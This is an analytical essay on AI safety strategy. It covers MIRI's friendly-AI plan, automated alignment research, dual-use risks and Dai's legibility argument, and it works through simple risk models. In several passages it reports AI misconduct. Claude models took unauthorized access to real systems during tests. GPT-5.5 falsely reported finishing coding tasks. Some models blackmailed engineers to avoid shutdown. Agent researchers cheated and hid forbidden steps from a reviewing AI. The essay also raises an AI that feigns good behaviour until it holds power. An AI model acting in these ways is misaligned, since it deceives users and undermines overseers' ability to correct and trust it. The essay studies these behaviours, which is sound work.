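The time people spend approving an agent's steps explains much of it. A job of 1,000 one-second steps takes an agent about 17 minutes. If a person spends 30 seconds approving each step, the same job takes more than eight hours of their attention.

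In the accidents of 2026, AI agents carried out intrusions that a tool could only have suggested, which supports Karnofsky's claim that agents are more dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Testers had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and it took a series of unauthorized actions.

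Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to deceive people has held up less well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites an OpenAI test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. The false claims were in its reports to the user, and a tool AI would still write such reports.

Developers train AI partly on human approval, which rewards answers that look right as well as answers that are right, so a model can learn to mislead people without being told to. Yudkowsky had worried about AI choosing explanations for their effect on the reader, but he expected the problem to come from a formula that somebody wrote down.

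### Learning safety by experiment

Ben Goertzel, who later considered an AI nanny, objected to the Institute's whole approach in a 2010 essay. He used the name "Scary Idea" for its central claim that anyone who builds an advanced AI without first proving it safe will very probably end the human race. Goertzel didn't believe people could work out a useful theory of AI ethics in advance. He wanted to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and household robots, study how they behaved, and develop the theory from the results.

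AI companies now work more or less this way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from tests in which models from several companies faced invented ethical dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic found the problem this way while checking its Claude 4 models during training, before it had hurt anyone. Its researchers then looked for training that would remove it.

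The method depends on dangerous behaviour appearing while the AI is still weak enough to correct. Karnofsky himself has given a good reason to doubt that it will. In July 2025 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that an AI that wanted power might do best by staying helpful, harmless and honest until people had put it in charge of everything. Researchers might suspect it, but they would have almost no convincing evidence because it would never have misbehaved.

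Karnofsky still thinks experiments have improved the field, because people can now choose a well-defined problem and find out whether they have solved it. The two views are compatible, because testing can remove many faults and still miss an AI that behaves well only until it has an opportunity to misbehave.

Developers also publish arguments about how much danger remains. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Karnofsky co-wrote, concludes that there is a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The independent evaluator METR reviewed the report. Its argument is much weaker than a proof, but outsiders can criticise it, and it is about systems that exist, though only the models of summer 2025.

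### Making everyone's projects a little safer

An early critic of the Institute's plan distinguished "singleton strategies", which aim to build one AI powerful enough to determine the world's future, from "safety strategies", which aim to build limited tools that help other AI projects avoid disaster. The critic argued that if some AI projects already endanger the world, a well-meant attempt to build a friendly AI adds another.

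Someone replied that an extra project adds less risk as the number of existing projects grows. Suppose each project has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Adding a second project raises the total risk from 10% to 19%, while adding an eleventh raises it from about 65% to 69%.

That reply is correct, but the same assumptions make a strong case for helping others:

| Change to ten projects with a 10% risk each | Total risk |
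|---|---|
| No change | 65% |
| One project becomes perfectly safe | 61% |
| Half of the projects halve their risk | 54% |
| All of the projects halve their risk | 40% |

A modest safety improvement that every developer adopts reduces risk much more than perfect safety in a single project, unless that project can stop all the others, as the direct strategy intended. The figures are also based on the assumption that no developer will move faster or take more risks because of a safety measure.

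Karnofsky's present view is close to this. In the interview with Wiblin, he compared AI safety with farm animal welfare campaigns that his former organisation, Open Philanthropy, had funded. Campaigners got better results by asking companies to promise cage-free eggs than by asking governments for new laws. The promises cost companies little, and once a few had made them, others followed. He thought companies had kept perhaps half of them, or somewhat more. He wants people to find AI safety measures that cost equally little, so that a company can adopt them without losing the race and its rivals will then copy them.

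He admits that the aim is only to improve the situation, and he sees no way to get the risk really low without government policy. He also isn't neutral, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president. His argument favours working at a leading AI company, which may also speed AI up. The comparison with eggs is weakest for expensive measures. Companies may agree to pay slightly more for eggs, but an AI company may still refuse to delay its best model for a year.

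### Letting AI do the research

The most ambitious version of this strategy is to have AI solve alignment. Carl Shulman, who discussed the term "AI control problem" with Dai, claimed that a few hundred fast AIs could do fifty years of human safety research in under a month.

The arithmetic works by a wide margin. At 1,200 times human speed, fifty years of thinking takes about 15 days. In a month, his 100 to 500 AIs would do 10,000 to 50,000 years of work, compared with 500 to 2,500 years for 10 to 50 people working for fifty years.

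Shulman aimed this argument at people who thought that MIRI had a fair chance of success and that the world was otherwise doomed. Anyone who believes a small team can solve the problem should expect a larger, faster team of AIs to solve it too. Dai accepted the argument as a reply to those people but thought it would mislead anyone who took it as a plan.

This plan needs AIs that are safe enough to employ before anyone has solved alignment. Shulman pointed out that society already restrains most people from crime, and that AI designers have advantages no police force has. Designers can test copies of an AI, read some of its internal states and change its desires. They could give it short time horizons, goals that are easy to satisfy, or rewards that only its makers can provide. The first AIs could then help improve these controls before people used more capable AIs.

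Dai thought the plan would help only in a narrow range of conditions. If countries cooperated closely, they could choose something safer, such as delaying AI while they developed brain emulation. If they didn't, somebody would probably use the same AIs to build a more powerful one first. Shulman answered that the leader in a technological race has usually been more than a month ahead.

### How much people would have to check

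A month is long enough only if people hardly check anything. Suppose 50 people review the AIs' work full-time. The time they need depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the research:

| Checking time as a share of research time | 500 years of research | 2,500 years of research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 days | 18 days |
| 1% | 5 weeks | 6 months |
| 10% | 1 year | 5 years |

Checking a formal proof can take far less than 0.1% of the time needed to produce it. Reviewing an argument about what an experiment means takes much longer. Taking five years instead of fifty would be a great improvement, but five years is still much longer than the United States' lead over China, which Scher and colleagues think is about six months.

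Experiments take time as well. If training a small model takes half an hour, an AI that thinks 1,200 times faster than a person has to wait the equivalent of 25 days for each result.

People can use AI to do checking that would take them years, but the AI can miss things. After the accidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet. At ten minutes each, one person would have needed about twelve working years to read them. The agents missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while preparing material for METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident.

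Using several hundred AIs may also create problems that using one doesn't. Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

### The automated researchers of 2026

Anthropic has now tried a small version of Shulman's idea twice. In the first study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This stands in for people trying to supervise an AI more intelligent than they are. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it reaches its full ability.

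According to Anthropic, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But The Decoder reported that the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the result on a production model.

The second study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), is larger and better protected against this sort of disappointment. It covered ten known failures, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model for about half an hour at a time, and shared their results.

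An agent's score on each test was the share of the remaining gap that its method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model goes from 40% to 85%, it has closed three quarters of the gap to 100%. The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by ignoring one test.

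Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they didn't let the agents copy good behaviour from a stronger AI. They also kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents.

According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on the hidden test. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents found real improvements and didn't just learn to pass particular tests.

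The agents' lead over people is less impressive than it first looks. Chen and colleagues gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours to propose ideas. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap while the human proposals averaged 20%, but the best human proposal was much closer to the agents' result. The researchers also couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good, luck alone would make the best one look about 2.6 standard deviations above average. The researchers cost $150 an hour and the agents about $4, so the agents' main advantage is that they can try far more ideas.

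Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model falls short of very good human researchers and doesn't cross the company's threshold for automated AI research.

Another experiment comes closer to what Shulman had in mind. Chen and colleagues asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to align an early version of Opus 4.8 taken from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 training examples and scored 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

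A weaker AI can therefore do useful alignment work on a stronger one, at least when the two are close in capability. On the capability index that Chen and colleagues used, Sonnet 5 scored 156 and the early Opus scored 158. Sonnet was also improving its score on the same kind of automated audit that produced the final figure, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last after heavy training on other tasks.

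Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated the format of a test or hid a forbidden step from the AI that reviewed their plans. None of the methods that the study reports came from cheating. The agents often revealed their intentions in their written reasoning, but Chen and colleagues warn that a researcher trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

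### Research that nobody can score

The August study worked partly because people had already built the tests. Chen and colleagues note that an automated researcher has no test to improve against when a failure is new, or too rare for anyone to have built one. They also expect alignment to progress more slowly than capability if the most serious failures appear only after an AI has worked for days, because each experiment would then take much longer.

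Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps people judge whether the next is safe to use. The result is an estimate of how likely it is that the new AI is secretly pursuing its own goals. This is the same problem as the AI at the dam, except that people have evidence instead of proof. Bowkis and colleagues think the plan could fail even if no AI is trying to sabotage it.

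Many steps towards that estimate have no clear right answer, such as deciding how well results from a test in an artificial setting apply to the real world. People judge such questions badly, so training AI to satisfy human judges produces errors that people tend to miss. An AI may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the AI being tested.

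Combining many results is another source of error. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that a new AI is scheming. A scheming AI would have a 50% chance of passing each of ten studies, while a safe one would always pass. If the AI passes all ten and the studies are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten studies share a false assumption that would let any scheming AI pass, the chance that it is scheming is about 9%. AIs with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions.

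Human researchers make these mistakes too, and science usually corrects them eventually. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research may not have that long, because people could discover an error only after deploying a dangerous AI. Their claim rests on argument, and nobody knows how often such errors would go undetected. But the argument applies to exactly the part of the work that the August study left to people.

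They see two possible remedies. Developers could train AI on questions with known answers and hope its judgement carries over to questions without known answers, or they could split hard questions into parts that people can judge, for instance by having two AIs debate. Neither remedy yet solves the problem of shared assumptions well.

### Whether AI's philosophy will keep up

Dai still worries, as he did about Shulman's plan, that AI will be better at technical problems than at philosophy. The research group Forethought interviewed him about whether leading AIs' skill in philosophy and strategy will inevitably lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. They also discussed whether people need to solve metaphilosophy (work out what philosophy is and how to do it well) before they can trust AI's answers about the long-run future.

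The evidence so far fits his prediction without confirming it. AI has advanced fastest where a computer or a test can check the answers, and the automated alignment researchers succeeded in that kind of work. Nobody has run a comparable study on philosophy, partly because there is no agreed way to score it. AI may be worse at philosophy, or people may be unable to tell how good it is. Either would be a problem for the plan, since somebody has to decide which of the AI's conclusions to act on.

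How far philosophy falls behind science depends partly on whether the two require different abilities. If careful reasoning is much the same in every field, AI that is better at science should also be better at philosophy. The gap also depends on commercial incentives, because companies earn more from AI that writes software than from AI that thinks well about ethics. They would have a reason to work on philosophy, though, if unsolved philosophical problems began to slow their other research.

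Some of Dai's readers think he asks for too much. One worried that nobody can make progress on metaphilosophy without drastically narrowing the question, and that people might use an unsolvable problem to justify costly policies such as a pause. There may also be no correct way to do philosophy, only habits people have picked up. That wouldn't make it safe to leave philosophy to AI, because an AI with different habits could reach different conclusions and nothing would show that either side was wrong.

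Shulman thought that AI with uneven abilities could still help. It could design other AIs that were better at philosophy, or it could solve the technical problems of brain emulation so that emulated human philosophers could do the work faster. The first option needs someone who can tell whether the new AI's philosophy is good. The second avoids that problem but takes longer, and rivals may go ahead in the meantime.

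Few people are working on any of this. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai asked why almost nobody else was interested in making AI philosophically competent, even as other areas of AI safety attracted more money and talent. He has since suggested on the Effective Altruism Forum that philosophers take on the more limited task of helping AI researchers and decision-makers see that the philosophical problems exist. He said that trying to solve the problems directly was probably not the best use of philosophers' time.

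## Whether safety work brings dangerous AI closer

Dai's advice to philosophers reflects a broader worry that people who try to make AI safe may bring an unfriendly AI closer. Other developers might use safety research to build more capable AI. Warnings about superintelligence might convince talented people and investors that it is possible and worth building. Fixing an AI's visible faults might also remove its makers' reasons for holding it back.

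These risks call for different remedies. Keeping a theorem secret stops rivals from using it, but doesn't help if the harm comes from a public talk or from a product that now looks safe enough to sell.

### Results that anyone can use

Research is dual-use if it helps to build an unfriendly AI as much as a friendly one. In the discussion under his 2011 post, Dai suggested that people interested in friendly AI should stick to topics that aren't dual-use. He thought metaethics and metaphilosophy were useful only for a friendly AI, whereas logical uncertainty, and to a lesser extent decision theory, could help anyone who wanted a more capable AI. He didn't think secrecy would solve this, because the results would probably leak quite quickly.

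This rule excludes most of the work needed to build a friendly AI. Yudkowsky estimated that 90% of that work is designing an AI that keeps its goals. If he is right, researchers who follow the rule don't work on the central problems, which somebody must still solve before anyone can build a friendly AI. Dai could accept that because he wanted more capable people to solve them later, but someone committed to the direct strategy would have to abandon it to follow the rule.

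It's also hard to tell in advance which topics are dual-use. Logical uncertainty was Dai's clearest example, but MIRI's main result on it describes a program far too slow to run, and AI companies built today's systems using other methods. Training on human feedback looked much more like pure safety work, but it became a standard part of commercial AI. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. In a ten-year retrospective, OpenAI lists the method among its "foundational results" of 2017, alongside a game-playing system and a language model, and says it needed to scale up all of them.

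A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, which Dai published in November 2025, thought that worrying about dual-use research had done more harm than good. It had scared people away from thinking about alignment in new and concrete ways, and the loss of good ideas outweighed any slowing of AI. Someone replied that advances in harmful capabilities seemed to outweigh the missed opportunities, but admitted that this would be hard to study without bias. The first commenter answered that the people advancing those capabilities had never cared about dual-use concerns. That seems right, and it limits what caution about dual-use research can achieve, because it restrains only the people who already worry.

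### How the warnings reached the founders

Shane Legg, who disputed Yudkowsky's plan in 2008, co-founded DeepMind in 2010. An article that Dai cites traces Legg's interest in general AI to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Yudkowsky had not yet turned to the friendliness problem and was promoting AI, so the talk's influence on Legg can't count as a side effect of safety work.

The Institute's circle also helped DeepMind find its first funding. According to *Book Review*, a Millicosm essay on Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Legg took his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, the Institute's conference, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky introduced them both to Peter Thiel, who invested. This account is second-hand, though Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *Sebastian Mallaby’s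 New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worries about the dangers of AI, also invested. He says his fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, though people sometimes describe him as an original backer.

Without the introduction, DeepMind might have failed, or it might only have spent some more months looking for money. *Book review*, another review of Mallaby's book, says that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because doing so was clearly contrarian. That suggests few others were willing to invest, which makes the introduction more important. On the other hand, the founders had already decided to build general AI and were travelling to find backers. DeepMind also kept going after Thiel stopped adding money by late 2012, until it sold itself to Google in 2014.

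The evidence is better for OpenAI, because a lawsuit between two of its founders made their emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a message that Sam Altman sent to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for somebody other than Google to do it first.

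The founders also planned some safeguards. In a June exchange reproduced in Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, Altman wanted to wait until the laboratory was under way before releasing a letter about regulation, along with some thoughts on the constraints the world needed for safety. Musk agreed. In a November email that OpenAI has since published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone could release technology that might endanger humanity.

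Their fear of AI was sincere, and it led them to build AI themselves. Musk had hoped for a counterweight to Google's dominance in AI (Fortune, 2023), which came partly from owning DeepMind. By 2023 Musk had left OpenAI and started a rival, xAI. According to Hagy (2023), the two men were racing each other to build a safe superintelligence because both believed AI could wipe out humanity.

In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI [artificial general intelligence] than anyone else". He said in the same message, quoted in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky was by then one of Altman's harshest critics, so the claim that he did more than anyone else may be partly a taunt, but Altman was in a good position to know why he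 started OpenAI.

Dario Amodei questioned MIRI's plan in the 2013 conversation, and by 2017 he was managing Paul Christiano's research on human feedback at OpenAI. In 2021 he and other OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, which they presented as a company devoted to AI safety. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic accepted that somebody would build powerful AI and concluded that it should be somebody careful, as Yudkowsky had concluded when he chose the Institute for that role.

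Dai argued in December 2025 that MIRI's plan had predictably inspired others to join a race. The commenter who had defended the plan as the least bad one replied that Yudkowsky had made two independent decisions, to try to build a friendly AI and to tell everyone that superintelligence was possible and dangerous. The commenter counted introducing DeepMind's founders to an investor as part of spreading the idea, and doubted that Hassabis founded a company to beat MIRI to superintelligence. The commenter thought Hassabis more likely expected MIRI to fail, since DeepMind took a very different technical approach.

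The commenter accepted that spreading the idea had probably brought AI closer, but argued that it had also created the field of alignment research, and that people whose lives are at risk should normally be told. Dai can't easily object to this, because in 2004 he urged the Institute to put more resources into "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI".

Under this distinction, the plan escapes most of the blame for DeepMind. The distinction helps less with OpenAI, whose founders seem to have adopted both the warning and the idea of a careful builder. In his message, Altman credits Yudkowsky with influencing the decision but doesn't say whether the warnings or the plan influenced it. People could also have arrived at "better us than Google" on their own, since rivals in most industries think something similar.

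Steering the transition without building AI therefore doesn't avoid this risk, because steering usually involves warning people too. The warnings may also have had some benefit. One forum user thought it a clear improvement that DeepMind and OpenAI led the field, because ten years earlier the user had expected general AI to come from finance or from companies with no interest in the danger.

### Solved problems as permission to deploy

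In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai made an argument that applies even to research with no technical use to a reckless developer. It contrasts his illegible problems, which may be obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, with legible ones, which company leaders and policymakers can recognise as unsolved. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, while they can see an unsolved safety problem.
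2. They may well deploy one whose unsolved problems they can't see.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward.
4. That leaves less time to solve the illegible problems, which could also be catastrophic.
5. So work on highly legible problems has little value for preventing catastrophe, and may do harm.

Making an illegible problem legible is then almost as good as solving it, because leaders will wait for the solution.

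Dai's examples of legible problems were an AI that openly wants to cause human extinction and one that helps terrorists build biological weapons on request. He added that the most legible problem at xAI was probably "wokeness". He gave no examples of illegible problems in the post because he expected most readers to dismiss them as not real problems. After many requests, he published a list a few days later. It includes open questions in decision theory and metaethics, AI that manipulates people without anyone intending it, the chance that enormous power over future space colonies would corrupt whoever received it, and the fact that illegible problems exist.

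Several readers rejected the first premise. One pointed out that alignment already has obvious unsolved problems and that leaders carry on anyway. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another reader expected competitive pressure to push leaders into deploying an AI even if somebody had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe.

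A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a powerful AI will be ready in ten years. Researchers will solve the one legible problem in ten years if they do extra safety work, and in fifteen if they don't. There is also one illegible problem, which somebody has a 5% chance of solving each year. Deployment goes well only if both problems are solved.

With the extra work, deployment comes in year 10, and the chance that it goes well is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Without it, leaders who wait until year 15 have a 54% chance of success, and leaders who don't wait have none. If q is the chance that they wait, the extra work helps whenever

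0.40 > 0.54q

This is true if q is below about 75%. If the legible problem has only a 50% chance of causing disaster when leaders ignore it, the threshold falls to about 60%. The numbers are invented, but in this model Dai's conclusion holds only if leaders are more likely than not to wait.

Dai answered that his argument could apply to whichever problems are actually likely to delay deployment. This keeps the argument valid, but it then covers much less research. The AI companies' pauses in 2026 suggest that visible failures can delay the strongest models for weeks, but we can't infer from them whether leaders would wait five years.

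John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agreed with much of the conclusion for a different reason. He thought people often solve legible problems in ways that make the illegible ones worse, and he wasn't very worried that progress on legible problems would make people overconfident. His central example was training on human feedback. An AI trained to please its judges stops doing things that look bad to them, but it may still do harmful things they don't notice. If Wentworth is right, work on legible problems can do harm even if it doesn't speed up deployment.

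Wentworth was suspicious of any argument that people shouldn't make a good change because others will respond badly to it. Dai asked how this differed from the usual case against making AI more capable. Wentworth said that capability research directly builds something dangerous, whatever other people decide. Dai replied that even a very capable AI does harm only if somebody deploys it too soon or fails to secure it. But an AI can also do damage during training or testing, as another reader pointed out and several accidents in 2026 have since shown.

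Other readers thought the hidden problems might become obvious to everyone as AI becomes more capable, without any special effort. Researchers who work now on problems that companies can't yet see would then have solutions ready when the companies need them. Dai is much more pessimistic about philosophical problems. One reader suggested leaving those until after a general AI exists, so long as people can still correct it. Dai worries that the people correcting it might make things worse, because human morality is itself partly a product of status contests.

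If Dai is right, a team that makes an illegible problem legible should consider moving on to another illegible one, because solving the first might now bring deployment closer. A reader objected that problems become legible gradually, and that working on a half-understood problem is a good way to get others to understand it.

Dai also applied the argument to campaigns for a halt. He thought MIRI focused too much on one danger, an AI that takes over because its goals are wrong. If somebody made a breakthrough on that problem, the public would see no reason to continue the halt, even though many other problems remained.

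### Christiano's defence of work on current models

Dai expected Christiano, who worked on human feedback at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, to object that some hidden problems can only be reached by working on visible ones first. For example, people may have to learn how to train an AI that isn't more capable than its supervisors before they can learn how to supervise one that is. Dai answered that Christiano should consider whether even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

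In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He never thought the method would be enough. People can't always judge the consequences of what an AI does, and an AI might behave well until it can cause trouble too quickly for anyone to stop it. But more ambitious methods, such as having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge, also require an AI to learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought even the basic version was impractical. He wanted to show that it worked so that people would start working on its deeper faults.

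He also answered the charge that human feedback covers up problems. Researchers can still train models without it, he argued, and using it makes realistic failures easier to produce and study, including models that mislead their supervisors. If developers hadn't had human feedback, they would have covered up the same faults with cruder fixes. He compared slowing AI by keeping it unhelpful to lobbying against a better tax code so that people will hate taxes more. Any delay might be followed by a sudden jump once people realised how capable the models already were.

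Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI, including early training of language models, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

A critic in the comments thought the effect was far larger, because human feedback had made ChatGPT possible and ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic put the extra investment at about $10 billion, out of $200–500 billion spent on AI that year, and estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought general AI 8 to 16 weeks closer. Christiano estimated one to four weeks. They disagreed even more about how much of ChatGPT's impact came from human feedback. The critic attributed at least half to it, or at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought a model trained only on examples of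 good conversations would have done about as well.

Christiano conceded that if his whole approach to alignment can't work, most of the benefits aren't real, and he would find the case against the research "pretty powerful". He didn't think anyone had shown this. The defence therefore depends on whether human feedback is a step towards supervising more capable AI, which Dai and Wentworth doubt.

### What would have happened anyway

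Nobody can observe how the last fifteen years would have gone without the safety researchers, so every estimate of their effect involves a guess about who would have done the same things later.

The best way to estimate how much a group sped things up with a dual-use result would be to see how much later a second group, with no contact with the first, discovered the same thing. This is difficult for training with human feedback. The critic noted that, before ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only other company focused on capabilities that had its own system for such training, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano expected that another OpenAI team, led by John Schulman, would have done the work anyway, but the critic replied that Schulman cared about safety too.

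They did find something close to a natural experiment. In early 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing, known as Sydney, whose behavior often alarmed its users. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without human feedback, and took its failure as evidence that human feedback was commercially essential. But nobody in the discussion knew for certain how Microsoft had trained it. Others thought the training had simply been poor, since earlier models trained without human feedback didn't repeat themselves as Sydney did. Sydney also searched the web, so users could plant text for it to find.

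The effect of publicity is hard to establish because it depends on a chain of events. If there was an even chance that DeepMind would have failed without the introduction to Thiel, and an even chance that nobody would have founded OpenAI without DeepMind, then the chance that OpenAI owes its existence to that introduction is one in four. Even if it does, other companies might have reached the same capabilities at about the same time. A good test would compare founders who had heard the warnings with similar people who hadn't, but there are too few founders, and nearly all of them know one another.

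To test Dai's argument about permission, someone would need records showing that a company held back an AI because of a particular fault, released it once researchers fixed it, and would otherwise have kept waiting. The pauses of 2026 are the closest examples, but the companies chose when to resume, and outsiders can't tell what they would have done if the repairs had taken a year.

### Joining the companies

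People who hope to steer AI from inside a company face the same objection as people who want to build a friendly AI themselves. Their technical work may make the company's AI more capable, their presence may reassure recruits and the public, and their fixes may allow the company to release the AI. They reason that the company will build it anyway, so it is better to have careful people involved, much as Altman argued in 2015.

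Christiano's defence of human feedback leaves this question open. In the same discussion, he said that to him the main argument that the work had done harm was that people motivated by safety had helped train language models at all.

Dai had often said that he wanted more philosophers to work on alignment, but he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic. He came up with his argument about legibility while trying to understand why. He realised that he wanted philosophers to work on problems that leaders couldn't yet see, and he thinks alignment work at AI companies is almost by definition about legible problems, the ones leaders can see. He makes exceptions for employees who can explain why their work isn't about legible problems, or who help colleagues see hidden ones. When a reader suggested that Carlsmith could do this at Anthropic, Dai agreed and hoped he would.

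Another reader defended Carlsmith's move even if he worked on something legible, such as the document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave. The reader argued that Anthropic was very unlikely to slow down because of flaws in that document, so Carlsmith's absence would make it worse without delaying dangerous AI. This is a good argument for tasks that nobody would delay a release for, but it is much weaker for an employee who fixes a fault that is holding up a release, or who is hard to replace.

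The direct strategy requires a complete theory of friendliness, while an employee can do some good without one. But an employee usually has no say over whether to launch, whereas a small group could decide to stop. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, rejects the idea that an AI is safer just because careful people build it: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." On that view, joining a company is worthwhile only if it changes what the company builds or makes the company more willing to stop.

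## How difficulty and risk decide between the strategies

Few people in this dispute expect their own strategy to work. They are choosing between plans that will probably fail, and the choice depends on how hard alignment is and how much a failed attempt at one plan would damage the others.

### Winning at all and winning one way

In 2012 Dai discussed open research on friendly AI with Vladimir Nesov, another regular writer on Less Wrong. Nesov agreed that people had only a "tiny" chance of building a friendly AI before someone built an unfriendly one, but he still wanted to encourage the research. "It doesn't matter how small a chance of winning there is", he wrote, as long as people's actions improve it.

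Dai accepted this for the total chance of a good outcome, but objected that Nesov was counting only the chance of winning by building a friendly AI directly. Open research might also help somebody build an unfriendly AI before anyone had uploaded or enhanced the people who could do better. It would then reduce the chance of winning by those routes, perhaps by more than it added to the chance of winning directly. Dai denied that this meant giving up, since people could still push for a good outcome in other ways.

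Nesov replied that an action can make an unfriendly AI more likely within a given number of years and still make it more likely that somebody eventually builds a friendly one. As he remembered it, he put the risk of never solving the problem at about 95% if people researched it before whole brain emulation arrived, and 97% if they didn't.

He also conceded that if a later attempt by uploaded or enhanced people had a much better chance, it would be worth sacrificing the present attempt to protect it. But he thought the later attempt was nearly as hopeless, because the danger from unfriendly AI would keep growing in the meantime and whoever won the race to emulation might use it to produce an unfriendly AI very quickly. He and Dai agreed on the principle but disagreed about how good the alternative was.

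Another participant thought nobody could predict the long-term effects well enough to justify a more predictable short-term danger. This participant wanted all the research to stop until the researchers had reached agreement with Dai and others who had reservations, but admitted to writing from a strong emotional reaction. Stopping also relies on a long-term prediction, though, because it helps only if something better comes along later.

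A critic who preferred "oracle" AIs thought a finished friendly AI would be safer than a finished oracle, but that people were much less likely to finish a friendly AI. With invented numbers, a 1% chance of finishing a friendly AI and a 90% chance that it then turns out well give a 0.9% chance of success, while a 10% chance of finishing an oracle and a 20% chance that it then turns out well give 2%. A reader defended him by pointing out that people choosing a plan should consider how achievable an outcome is, as well as how good it would be.

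### A simple model of the choice

A formula makes the argument between Dai and Nesov easier to judge. The model below is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

- s is the chance that steering leads to a good outcome if there is no direct project.
- f is the chance that a direct project succeeds in building a friendly AI.
- u is the chance that the project causes an unfriendly AI first, either by building one or by helping somebody else to.

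If the project does neither, steering still has its usual chance. The total chance of a good outcome with the project is therefore

f + (1 − f − u)s

Without the project it is s. The project helps only if

f/u > s/(1 − s)

The gain from the project is f(1 − s), the chance that it succeeds where steering would have failed. The loss is us, the chance that it ruins a future that steering would have saved. Suppose f is 2% and u is 10%, so the project is five times as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one:

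| Good outcome without the project (s) | Good outcome with the project |
|---|---|
| 3% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 6.4% |
| 10% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 19.6% |
| 40% | 37.2% |

The project helps when s is 5% and hurts when s is 20%, although it is equally dangerous in both cases. When steering is unlikely to succeed, most of the futures that the project ruins would have gone badly anyway. The break-even value of s is f/(f + u), or about 17% here, which is the chance that the AI is friendly if the project determines the outcome.

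The 3% row is close to Nesov's estimate that research would raise the chance of success from 3% to about 5%. To reject the project on these numbers, Dai would need to think that steering had a better than 17% chance. But he thought present humans were much more likely to build an unfriendly AI than a friendly one. If f is 0.5% instead of 2%, the break-even point falls to about 5%.

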